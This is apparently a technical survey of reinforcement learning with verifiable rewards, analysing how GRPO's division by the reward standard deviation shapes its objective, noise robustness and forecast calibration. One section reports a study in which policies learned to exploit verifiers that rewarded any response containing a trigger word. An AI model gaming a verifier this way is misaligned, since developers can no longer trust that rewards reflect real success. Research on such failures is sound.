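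In other experiments in the survey, Lv and colleagues reversed all rewards on 40% of the training questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without reversed rewards. Reversal leaves a question's reward variance unchanged but reverses its gradient, so the model must have learned something that carried over from the 60% of questions with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards.

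In coding experiments by Plesner and colleagues, reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Zero-variance groups may explain part of the difference. If all eight responses in a group are wrong, reversing the whole group still gives them equal rewards. If each reward instead has a 10% chance of being reversed, at least one wrong response gets a reward of 1 in 57% of such groups, and GRPO then trains on that error.

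### Can random rewards improve a model?

If rewards are completely random, the expected policy gradient is zero. Yet R. Shao and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. The gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

One explanation is that GRPO's clipping makes the update differ from the true policy gradient in a way that can strengthen the model's existing habits, such as reasoning in code. A competing analysis finds this effect too small to matter and attributes the gains to the strength of the model. A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Prior exposure would explain why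 the model could easily produce correct answers, but not why training made them more likely. The question remains open, and a gain on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a reward carried useful information.

### Errors that a policy can learn to exploit

Real verifiers rarely err at random. A rule that rejects "0.5" when the answer key lists "1/2" will do so every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the claim that training with verifiable rewards is robust to noise. They argue that some of the evidence for it comes from "noisy" data that contained many correct labels, and some from random errors, which differ from the errors rule-based verifiers make.

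In experiments that Gupta and Joshi summarise, the wrong labels were the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and by 9.8 points with 100%. Such a label produces ordinary reward variance, but the responses that score above average are the ones that repeat a particular mistake. Unlike random noise, these rewards have a nonzero covariance with the log-probability gradient, so more samples only give a more accurate estimate of an update in the wrong direction.

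Misleading rewards do the most damage when one simple trick earns them on every prompt. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with verifiers that accepted any response containing a trigger. The pass rate ended at 0.6% when the trigger was the word "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. It levelled off at 64.3% when the trigger was the opening word "Certainly". The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

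The drop in accuracy tracked the product of the trigger's initial frequency and its advantage. The same product determines whether a mediocre response displaces the best one. Once every response contains a reliable trigger, all rewards are 1 and the reward variance is zero, as it would be if the policy had solved every problem.

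## What objective does dividing by the standard deviation optimise?

GRPO divides by the reward standard deviation, which enlarges the update from prompts with low reward variance and so partly offsets their vanishing gradients. The division also changes the training objective. With 0/1 rewards and large groups, GRPO maximises the arcsine of the square root of the pass rate instead of the pass rate.

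### The arcsine objective

In a large group, the reward standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so GRPO's expected update for a prompt is close to $\nabla p / \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. By the chain rule, the gradient of any function $h(p)$ is $h'(p)\,\nabla p$. The function with derivative $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which gives

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}.$$

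*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) both derive this result. It holds when there is no KL penalty and the policy is updated only once per batch of responses, so clipping has no effect.

The function $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ rises from 0 at a pass rate $p$ of 0% to $\pi$ at 100%, and it is steepest at the two ends. For a single prompt, gradient ascent on this function is the same as gradient ascent on $p$ with a learning rate that varies with $p$. With several prompts, it changes which trade-offs between prompts raise the objective. If an update raises one prompt's pass rate from 50% to 53% and lowers another's from 2% to 1%, the sum of the pass rates goes up by 0.02, but the sum of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ goes down by 0.02. The sum of $\log p$ goes down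 by 0.63.

Statisticians use the same function as a *variance-stabilising transformation*. A pass rate estimated from $G$ responses has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/G}$, which depends on $p$. After the transformation, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{G}$ unless the pass rate is too close to 0% or 100%. Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave open whether this property makes training more stable.

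In the one-logit example, the log-odds now rise at speed $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ instead of $p(1-p)$. The time to get from $p_0$ to one half becomes

$$\frac{2(1-2p_0)}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}.$$

With the division, training takes 19.7 units of time from an initial pass rate of 1% and 200 from 0.01%, compared with 108 and 10,017 without it. A hundredfold drop in the initial pass rate therefore makes training about ten times longer with the division, rather than about a hundred times longer.

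### Each advantage formula implies an objective

Davis and Recht prove a general result for 0/1 rewards. Suppose the advantage of a response depends only on whether it is correct and on how many of the other $G-1$ responses in its group are correct. If $s$ of the others are correct, let $b_s$ be its advantage when it is correct and $a_s$ its advantage when it is incorrect. The expected update is then $h'(p)\,\nabla p$, with

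$$h'(p) = \sum_{s=0}^{G-1} (b_s - a_s) \binom{G-1}{s} p^s (1-p)^{G-1-s}.$$

With the other responses fixed, the remaining response receives either $b_s$ or $a_s$, so the gradient of its expected value is $(b_s - a_s)\,\nabla p$. Averaging over the possible values of $s$ gives the formula.

Every such advantage formula therefore makes training climb some function $h$ of the pass rate:

- REINFORCE without a baseline sets $b_s = 1$ and $a_s = 0$, so $h(p) = p$. RLOO has the same objective.
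- Rejection sampling keeps only the correct responses and finetunes the model on their average log-probability gradient. Its $h$ approaches $\log p$, apart from a constant, as groups grow.
- GRPO's $h$ approaches $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.
- Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives roughly the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues also work in the other direction. To climb a chosen function $F$, they set each advantage to $F'(\hat p)\,(r_i - \hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the share of correct responses in the group. They use this correspondence to explain a common modification of GRPO, which multiplies its update by the failure rate $1-\hat p$ to emphasise hard prompts. In large groups, the modified method maximises

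$$\arcsin\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

The second term is the standard deviation of the reward. The method therefore favours some spread in rewards across the policy's responses, although the sum is still highest at a pass rate of 100%.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain $h(p) = p$. They compare the decision to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, neither of which is always better. All the functions increase with $p$, so a policy flexible enough to solve every prompt maximises all of them at once. But training usually stops well before that point, and the choice of $h$ affects which prompts the policy learns to solve first.

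### What small groups change

The arcsine has an infinite slope at a pass rate of zero, but no finite group can reproduce that. Under GRPO, a group with $k$ correct responses contributes $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ times the difference between the average log-probability gradients of its correct and incorrect responses. Averaging over $k$ gives the exact weight on $\nabla p$:

$$h'(p) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{k(G-k)}\right]}{G\,p(1-p)}.$$

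*Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent formula and shows that this weight is at most $\sqrt{1-1/G}$ times its large-group value. The shortfall is largest when successes are rare. As $p$ goes to zero, the weight approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.6 for groups of eight, while the large-group formula grows without limit.

The next table compares the weights. Since $\nabla p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient gap, a large weight can still produce a small update, so the last column gives the expected update from a prompt with a 1% pass rate as a percentage of that from a prompt with a 50% pass rate, assuming gradient gaps of equal length. MaxRL is a method that divides by the mean reward.

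| Method | Weight at $p=0.01$ | At $p=0.1$ | At $p=0.5$ | Update at 1%, relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, RLOO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4% |
| GRPO, $G=8$ | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 6% |
| GRPO, $G=16$ | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 8% |
| GRPO, very large $G$ | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2 | 20% |
| MaxRL, $G=8$ | 6.8 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 14% |
| MaxRL, $G=16$ | 14.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 28% |
| Exact $\log p$ | 100 | 10 | 2 | 198% |
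| Exact log-odds | 101 | 11.1 | 4 | 100% |

With eight responses per prompt, GRPO shifts little of the update towards hard prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation gives them more weight, but most of that increase applies to easier prompts too, and raising the learning rate would have the same effect. Davis and Recht also note that many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, which moves the objective back towards $h(p) = p$ if the constant is large enough.

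The one-logit example shows how much this matters. These times use the exact expected update for each group size, without sampling noise:

| Method | Time from 1% to 50% | Time from 0.01% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 108 | 10,017 |
| GRPO, $G=8$ | 44 | 3,790 |
| GRPO, very large $G$ | 19.7 | 200 |
| MaxRL, $G=8$ | 18 | 1,440 |
| Exact $\log p$ | 5.6 | 10.2 |

Starting from a success rate $p_0$ of 0.01%, GRPO with groups of eight is 2.6 times faster than REINFORCE, which is almost exactly the speedup REINFORCE would get from a learning rate $\sqrt{7}$ times higher. GRPO's training time still grows in proportion to $1/p_0$. The much slower growth under the arcsine objective appears only if groups are large enough to contain successes regularly.

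### How far can GRPO raise the pass rate?

The arcsine objective describes a single small update. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, asks where repeated updates lead when GRPO has a KL penalty but no clipping. In this analysis, each round computes the advantages from the previous policy and then finds the policy that maximises the average advantage minus the penalty. With a penalty coefficient $\beta$, the solution is

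$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{A(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference policy.

For a prompt with pass rate $p$, a correct response has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and an incorrect one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. On a hard prompt, GRPO mainly reinforces the rare successes, and on an easy prompt it mainly penalises the rare failures. The two advantages differ by $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the reward standard deviation. Mroueh's recursion for the pass rate therefore has a simple form in log-odds:

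$$\log\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{1}{\beta\,\sigma_{n-1}}.$$

Mroueh adds a small constant to the variance to keep the last term finite. Since that term is always positive, any pass rate at which the recursion settles is higher than the reference policy's. Mroueh calls this success amplification. It also happens without dividing by the standard deviation, because the same derivation still adds $1/\beta$ to the log-odds. The division makes the increase larger, especially where reward variance is low.

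For example, with a strong penalty of $\beta = 5$ and a reference pass rate of 1%, the first round raises the pass rate to 7.0%. The standard deviation is now larger, so the second round adds less to the reference log-odds and the pass rate drops to 2.2%. It then rises to 3.8% and eventually settles at about 3.1%. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the pass rate would be 1.2%. The pass rate doesn't always settle. With the same penalty and a reference pass rate of 0.1%, it jumps to more than a third, falls back to about 0.15% and keeps oscillating.

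Mroueh tested the theory by training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with groups of 16 and $\beta = 0.1$. The average pass rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, while questions that the model had never solved in 50 attempts barely improved. The theory correctly predicts an increase, but a much larger one. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives a final pass rate above 99.99% for any prompt that the reference policy solves at least 2% of the time. Mroueh attributes the gap to statistical and computational errors. The theory also assumes that each round finds the best policy for every prompt separately, whereas the model trained for only one epoch and was tested on questions it had not trained on.

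### Dividing by the mean reward instead

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, which gets closer to the gradient of $\log p$. Its researchers argue that $\log p$ is the natural objective because supervised training of a classifier maximises the log-probability of the correct label. MaxRL changes one line of GRPO, replacing the standard deviation with the group's mean reward:

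$$A_i^{\text{MaxRL}} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

When two of eight responses are correct, MaxRL gives the correct ones an advantage of 3 and the incorrect ones −1, while GRPO gives them 1.732 and −0.577. The ratio between the two advantages is the same under both methods, so MaxRL only changes how much the group counts relative to groups from other prompts.

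The estimator is easiest to analyse without the baseline. It then averages the log-probability gradients of the correct responses alone, as in the rejection sampling that Davis and Recht studied. If the group contains a success, the expected value of this average is $g^+ = \nabla \log p$. If not, the update is zero. A group contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^G$, so the expected update is

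$$\frac{1-(1-p)^G}{p}\,\nabla p.$$

With the baseline, and with no update for groups that fail completely, the exponent becomes $G-1$. The corresponding objective is the start of a series for the logarithm:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Each $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ responses all fail. REINFORCE maximises the first term, and MaxRL maximises the first $G-1$ terms. A larger group therefore brings MaxRL's objective closer to $\log p$ as well as reducing noise, whereas under RLOO it only reduces noise.

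The researchers first tested MaxRL on ImageNet, an image-classification dataset on which they could also maximise $\log p$ exactly. The untrained classifier picked the right label about 0.1% of the time. REINFORCE barely improved on this. GRPO improved with more samples per image but still did worse than MaxRL, which nearly matched exact maximisation with 1,024 or more samples. It needed that many because, according to the formula, the MaxRL weight at a pass rate of 0.1% is 64% of the exact weight with 1,024 samples, but only 1.5% with 16.

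In the second test, a transformer with 3 million parameters learned to solve mazes by training on a million different ones. MaxRL with 4 responses per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. Both results held for the pass rate and for *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ responses is correct.

When the researchers trained a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 model on GSM8K for 50 epochs, MaxRL improved more slowly at first. Pass rates for RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 epochs, while MaxRL overtook them at around 30 and kept improving. Only MaxRL consistently raised pass@k above the original model's. RLOO and GRPO lowered it substantially, so they made the model's usual answers more reliable but made it less likely to solve a problem at least once in k attempts.

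The largest models tested were Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 responses per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on the pass rate. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, it also improved pass@k over both GRPO and the original model. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer responses than the GRPO models to solve the same share of problems. That gain depends on having such a verifier when the model is in use, which may be possible for programming or formal proofs.

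The researchers suspect that GRPO loses pass@k partly because its weights rise again on very easy prompts, but they did not isolate this cause. With 16 responses, GRPO's weight is 3.7 at a pass rate of 99%, the same as at 1%, while MaxRL's weight at 99% is 1.0.

### Is log p the best target?

*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) places REINFORCE and maximum likelihood in a family of objectives with weights $p^{-\gamma}$. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives REINFORCE, $\gamma = 1$ gives maximum likelihood ($\log p$), and larger values emphasise hard prompts even more. Zheng argues that no single $\gamma$ is always best. If developers care about the average pass rate after a limited number of steps, heavily weighting prompts that barely respond to training can waste much of each update.

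Another drawback is noise. Without a baseline, a MaxRL group with one success produces an update as large, on average, as a group with sixteen, but that update depends on a single response. Values of $\gamma$ above 1 amplify that response further. Zheng supports the argument with theory and stylised examples, not with trained language models.

Zheng also warns that changing the objective changes the size of the update, so when methods are compared at a single learning rate, one may do better only because its updates are larger. The ImageNet experiment largely avoids this problem because the researchers tried eight learning rates and found that the same one generally worked well for all methods, but the maze experiment used one fixed rate for every method.

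*ANCORA* (2026), which trains a model through self-play on questions it generates, divides by the mean reward, as MaxRL does. In early runs, its developers found no large or consistent difference in final performance between this and dividing by the standard deviation, though they note that the runs were not a controlled comparison. They chose the mean for its mathematical properties.

### No reweighting helps a group without a success

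When every response in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and scaling them has no effect, so GRPO and MaxRL both skip the group. At a pass rate of 0.01%, every response fails in 99.8% of groups of 16.

Davis and Recht describe a version of rejection sampling that follows the gradient of $\log p$ exactly. It samples responses to a prompt until it has a fixed number of correct ones, then averages their log-probability gradients. At a pass rate of 0.01%, each correct response takes 10,000 attempts on average. If the model cannot produce a correct response, the sampling never ends.

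## When does dividing by the standard deviation help, and when does it harm?

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can speed up training with exact 0/1 rewards, because it enlarges the steps on prompts with low reward variance, where the objective is flatter and larger steps are safe. The division does harm when small reward differences are mostly noise, or when the reward depends on a chance outcome, as in probability forecasting.

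### Low variance limits curvature

The *curvature* of a prompt's expected reward measures how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. A gradient is reliable only over distances on which it stays roughly the same, so optimisation theory recommends a step size inversely proportional to the largest possible curvature. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove that the reward variance limits this curvature. For 0/1 rewards, their Lemma 3.1 says

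$$\|\nabla^2 V(x)\| \le 4X^2\, p(1-p).$$

The left side is the largest curvature in any direction. The lemma covers log-linear policies, in which each response $y$ has a fixed feature vector $\phi(y)$ and a logit $\phi(y) \cdot \theta$. $X$ is the largest norm of any prompt's matrix of feature vectors. Ge and colleagues also assume that each prompt has exactly one correct response.

A short proof works without that last assumption. In a log-linear policy, the curvature in a direction $u$ of unit length is

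$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r-p)\,(u \cdot g(y))^2\right].$$

The average of $|r-p|$ is $2p(1-p)$, and $(u \cdot g(y))^2$ is at most $2X^2$. Multiplying the two gives the lemma.

The lemma gives only an upper bound on curvature, so a low-variance prompt must have a flat objective, but a high-variance prompt may also have little curvature. In the one-logit example, the curvature is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which is zero at a pass rate of 50%, where the variance is highest.

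A step can also move the policy to parameters where the reward variance is higher. Lemma 3.3 accounts for this by bounding the curvature by $\tfrac{5}{2}X^2\sigma$ within a distance of $\sigma/X$ from the current parameters, where $\sigma$ is the current reward standard deviation. A safe step size is then proportional to $1/\sigma$, and GRPO provides this scaling by dividing by $\sigma$.

However, the same argument would justify dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation if steps are short enough. Ge and colleagues also prove that moving the parameters by a distance of $d/X$ changes the variance by a factor of at most $e^{2d}$, so the curvature stays proportional to $\sigma^2$ throughout a short step.

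### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Ge and colleagues compare GRPO with REINFORCE, which here subtracts the mean reward but does not divide. Both use exact gradients and update on one randomly chosen prompt at a time. The theorem assumes that the feature vectors of different prompts are orthogonal, so an update on one prompt leaves all others unchanged. With a step size of $1/X^2$ for REINFORCE and $2/(5X^2)$ for GRPO, a step on a prompt raises its expected reward by at least

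$$\frac{\|\nabla V(x)\|^2}{2X^2} \;\text{ (REINFORCE)}, \qquad \frac{\|\nabla V(x)\|^2}{5X^2\sigma} \;\text{ (GRPO)}.$$

GRPO's guarantee is better when $\sigma$ is below 0.4, which means a pass rate below 20% or above 80%. Averaged over prompts and training steps, this becomes the condition

$$C(T) = \tfrac{5}{2} \times \text{(average reward standard deviation)} < 1.$$

The theorem bounds the smallest squared gradient that training reaches within $T$ steps. A policy in a flat region has a tiny gradient from the start, so the theorem does not show that GRPO leaves the region sooner. It also compares guarantees rather than actual speeds. The orthogonality assumption is also strong, because it means that training on one prompt cannot help with another.

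To avoid that assumption, Ge and colleagues introduce IS-GRPO (importance-sampling GRPO), which samples each prompt with probability proportional to $\sigma$ and then applies GRPO's normalised update. The sampling cancels the division by $\sigma$, so the expected update follows the gradient of the average pass rate, whereas ordinary GRPO follows the gradient of the arcsine objective.

The guarantee for IS-GRPO has two terms. The first is REINFORCE's corresponding term multiplied by twice the average standard deviation, a factor that cannot exceed 1. The second comes from randomly drawing prompts, and it was of similar size for both methods in the run that Ge and colleagues measured.

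In practice $\sigma$ isn't known for every prompt, so IS-GRPO keeps a running estimate for each one. The estimate starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way towards the latest group's value whenever the prompt comes up. Prompts that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails soon become rare in the batches.

### Did the division help in real training runs?

Ge and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on an easy and a hard part of GSM8K, with eight responses per prompt and three runs per method. They also tried *batch-wide normalisation*, which subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch.

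For the first 100 steps the methods performed alike. By step 300, GRPO led REINFORCE by about 3 points on the easy part and 7 points on the hard part. The leads then shrank. The accuracies at step 500, in percent with the standard deviation across runs, were:

| Divisor | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation (GRPO) | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 |
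| Batch standard deviation | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 |
| None (REINFORCE) | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |

All methods used the learning rate that worked best for REINFORCE, so poor tuning of REINFORCE does not explain GRPO's lead. But with only three runs per method, the 1.8-point difference between group and batch normalisation on the hard part is not statistically significant.

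The size of this difference is surprising. In a mixed group of eight, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division changes the relative weight of two mixed groups by a factor of 1.5 at most. AdamW largely cancels any factor that all groups share. The theory, by contrast, relies on factors that grow without limit as the variance falls. The condition $C(T) < 1$ also held from the beginning, yet the division made no visible difference in the first 100 steps. Ge and colleagues conclude that the prompts that still produce a gradient must also differ in variance.

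Their checks of the assumptions gave mixed results. Reward variance correlated with a stand-in for curvature at the same checkpoint (0.41), but not with its value at other checkpoints. The correlation is only indirect support, because the stand-in measures how sensitive the log-probabilities are to the parameters and does not involve rewards. Gradients of different prompts were nearly orthogonal at the start but became increasingly coupled during training.

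The results for 7-billion-parameter models depended on the training data. After training on the harder levels of MATH, GRPO scored about 6 points higher than REINFORCE and 2 points higher than batch-wide normalisation on AMC, a set of competition problems. However, each method was run only once. In another experiment, the model could already solve 68% of the 256 training prompts. Over the last three evaluations, accuracy on those prompts averaged 87.1% for IS-GRPO, 86.1% for REINFORCE, 85.9% for GRPO and 85.4% for batch-wide normalisation, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across three runs.

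The choice among the three divisors made no clear difference here, and IS-GRPO's lead is too small to be certain. If the lead is real, it probably comes from sampling fewer solved prompts, because GRPO divides the same way and did not lead.

### Does it overweight very easy and very hard prompts?

In the best-known objection, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation creates a difficulty bias, because it gives more weight to questions whose rewards are almost all 0 or almost all 1. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group mean and leaves out the division.

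According to Bay and Yearick, a group's update is proportional to $\sigma$ under GRPO and to $\sigma^2$ under Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, a group with one correct response out of eight therefore gets an update 66% as large as an otherwise similar group with four correct responses. Under Dr. GRPO, it gets one 44% as large. Dividing by $\sigma$ shifts weight towards groups with mostly correct or mostly incorrect responses, but balanced groups still get the largest updates.

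This shift is a bias if the goal is the average pass rate, but not if it is the arcsine objective, which also rises with every prompt's pass rate. The case for calling it a bias is stronger for easy prompts, because a group with seven correct responses out of eight gets the same boost as a group with one, although its prompt has much less room to improve.

The experiments by Liu, Chen and colleagues don't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because Dr. GRPO removes both that division and GRPO's division by response length. They blame the division by length for making incorrect responses longer. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH, Dr. GRPO kept incorrect responses much shorter. Ge and colleagues changed only the divisor in their runs, and found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation either helped or made no clear difference.

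### A bias in mixed groups

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a different problem in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. Only mixed groups produce an update, and on hard prompts these groups contain more successes, on average, than the pass rate predicts. Their mean reward therefore overestimates the pass rate, which makes the advantages too low. On easy prompts, the mean reward is too low and the advantages are too high. If the pass rate is below $1/G$, every response in every mixed group gets too low an advantage, because even one success puts the group mean above the pass rate.

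For a pass rate of 5% and groups of eight, subtracting the group mean gives these average advantages:

| Response | Using the exact pass rate | In mixed groups | In all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Incorrect | −0.05 | −0.145 | −0.044 |

In mixed groups, incorrect responses get a penalty almost three times the correct size. But two thirds of groups contain only failures, and incorrect responses in those groups get no penalty. Over all groups the errors cancel, and both averages are exactly 7/8 of the correct value. This is the harmless constant factor $(G-1)/G$ that comes from using GRPO's baseline instead of RLOO's. Yang, Chen and colleagues state that their result holds only within mixed groups and that the group mean is unbiased overall.

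They also prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the error. In the same example, a correct response should have a normalised advantage of 4.36, but it averages 2.35, so the division increases the shortfall from 12.5% to 46%. Including the zero-variance groups does not help. The same small-group effect keeps GRPO from fully matching the arcsine objective on hard prompts, but it does not change the expected direction of the update.

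To correct the error, Yang, Chen and colleagues track the policy's accuracy across batches, then strengthen updates from prompts that are hard for it and weaken updates from easy ones. This improved GRPO and several of its variants on five mathematics benchmarks. The average over all groups has no directional bias to correct, so the improvement more likely came from favouring hard prompts.

### Graded rewards can change the gradient's direction

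A general result by Davis and Recht implies that, with 0/1 rewards, dividing by the standard deviation does not change the expected direction of a prompt's update. Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) confirm this in *GradAlign*, which presents a method for choosing training problems, but show that it does not hold for graded rewards.

Suppose that a policy with one logit per response chooses among three responses with equal probability, and that the rewards are 0, 1 and 3. The mean is 4/3, and the gradient with respect to the three logits is

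$$\tfrac{1}{9}(-4,\,-1,\,5).$$

Now take groups of two and divide by the standard deviation. The better response in a pair always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are. The best response wins against both of the others, the middle one wins once and loses once, and the worst loses twice. Each pair of different responses comes up with probability 2/9 and shifts the two logits by ½ in opposite directions, so the expected update is

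$$\tfrac{1}{9}(-2,\,0,\,2).$$

The middle response earns less than average, so the true gradient lowers its logit, but the normalised update leaves it unchanged.

The two directions are only 11 degrees apart here, but the division can also reverse an update. Suppose one parameter controls how often the policy uses a risky style instead of a safe one. A safe response always gets a reward of 1, while a risky one gets 3 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise. The risky style has a higher average reward, 1.2, but it scores lower than the safe style in 60% of comparisons. In groups of two, GRPO therefore trains the policy to use the safe style.

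The distortion fades in large groups, where the standard deviation is nearly the same from one group to the next.

### When small differences are mostly noise

Graded rewards can also lie very close together. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. GRPO assigns advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 to both groups. *SAPD* (2026) states formally that the normalised advantage vector has length $\sqrt{G}$ however small the spread of rewards, unless the spread is so small that the constant in the denominator matters.

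Dividing by a small standard deviation is harmless if the small differences between rewards are real. *SAPD*, which omits the division, cautions that a small spread does not prove that the rewards are uncertain. But reward model scores contain errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true quality plus random noise, and concludes that the division helps when rewards are reliable and harms when they are noisy and close together.

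Suppose a batch has two prompts, and the rewards for both carry noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The responses' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 for the first prompt and 0.01 for the second. With large groups, noise accounts for 0.9% of the batch's total squared advantage without division and 40% with it, nearly all from the second prompt. Division gives the second prompt's unreliable gradient estimate as much influence as the first prompt's reliable one, though it does not make the second estimate any less reliable.

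Wang and colleagues prove a matching lower bound in *RAGEN-2*. For a given level of noise, the error in a prompt's normalised gradient grows at least in inverse proportion to the prompt's reward variance. The bound is zero without noise, so it is not a reason to avoid normalising exact 0/1 rewards.

Experimental results are consistent with this distinction. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, removing the division improved the quality and diversity of responses when the reward came from a reward model, but had little effect with sparse, noise-free rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* reports faster improvement and a higher peak reward without the division. However, that experiment replaced the division with a fixed multiplication by 6, so the overall size of the updates may have contributed to the gains.

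### Why GRPO makes probability forecasts overconfident

Dividing by the standard deviation does the clearest harm when a model has to state the probability of an uncertain event. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) rewards a forecast $q$ with $\log q$ if the event happens and $\log(1-q)$ if it does not. The expected reward is highest when $q$ equals the event's true probability $c$.

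Dividing by the standard deviation removes that property. All responses in a group face the same outcome, so GRPO normalises separately for each outcome. Suppose that the policy's forecasts cluster around $q$ with a small spread $\delta$:

- If the event happens, the reward rises with the forecast at a rate of $1/q$, and the group's standard deviation is about $\delta/q$. After the division, the rate is $1/\delta$.
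- If it does not happen, the rate is $-1/(1-q)$ and the standard deviation about $\delta/(1-q)$. After the division, the rate is $-1/\delta$.

The average push on the forecast is therefore

$$\frac{c - (1-c)}{\delta} = \frac{2c-1}{\delta},$$

which does not depend on $q$. Whenever the event is more likely than not, training keeps pushing the forecast up, even when it is already too high. Without the division, the push is $\frac{c}{q} - \frac{1-c}{1-q}$, which vanishes at the honest forecast.

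Bereket and Leskovec saw this behaviour in a small simulation with 20 categories of question. GRPO drove the forecasts to 1%, the lowest available value, when the true probability was below one half, and to 99%, the highest, when it was above. They then trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict whether perturbing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

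| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so it does not reveal the problem. The gene experiment may overstate the harm in practice, because GRPO's validation reward began to fall early and the researchers evaluated a late checkpoint to see the effect of continued training.

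Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to events with several possible outcomes. They show that in large groups, dividing by the standard deviation changes the training target for outcome $k$ from its true probability $c_k$ to a value proportional to $c_k/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the rewards when outcome $k$ occurs. With true probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the target becomes 77%, 19% and 3%. Other standard deviations could instead flatten the forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

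One experiment tested the effect of dividing by the standard deviation on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that searched news articles and forecast real events. Forecasts were graded by Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, so lower is better. The untrained model scored 0.731. When the Brier score was also the reward, training with the division worsened the score to 0.763, while training without it improved the score to 0.673. With a logarithmic reward, the scores were 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it.

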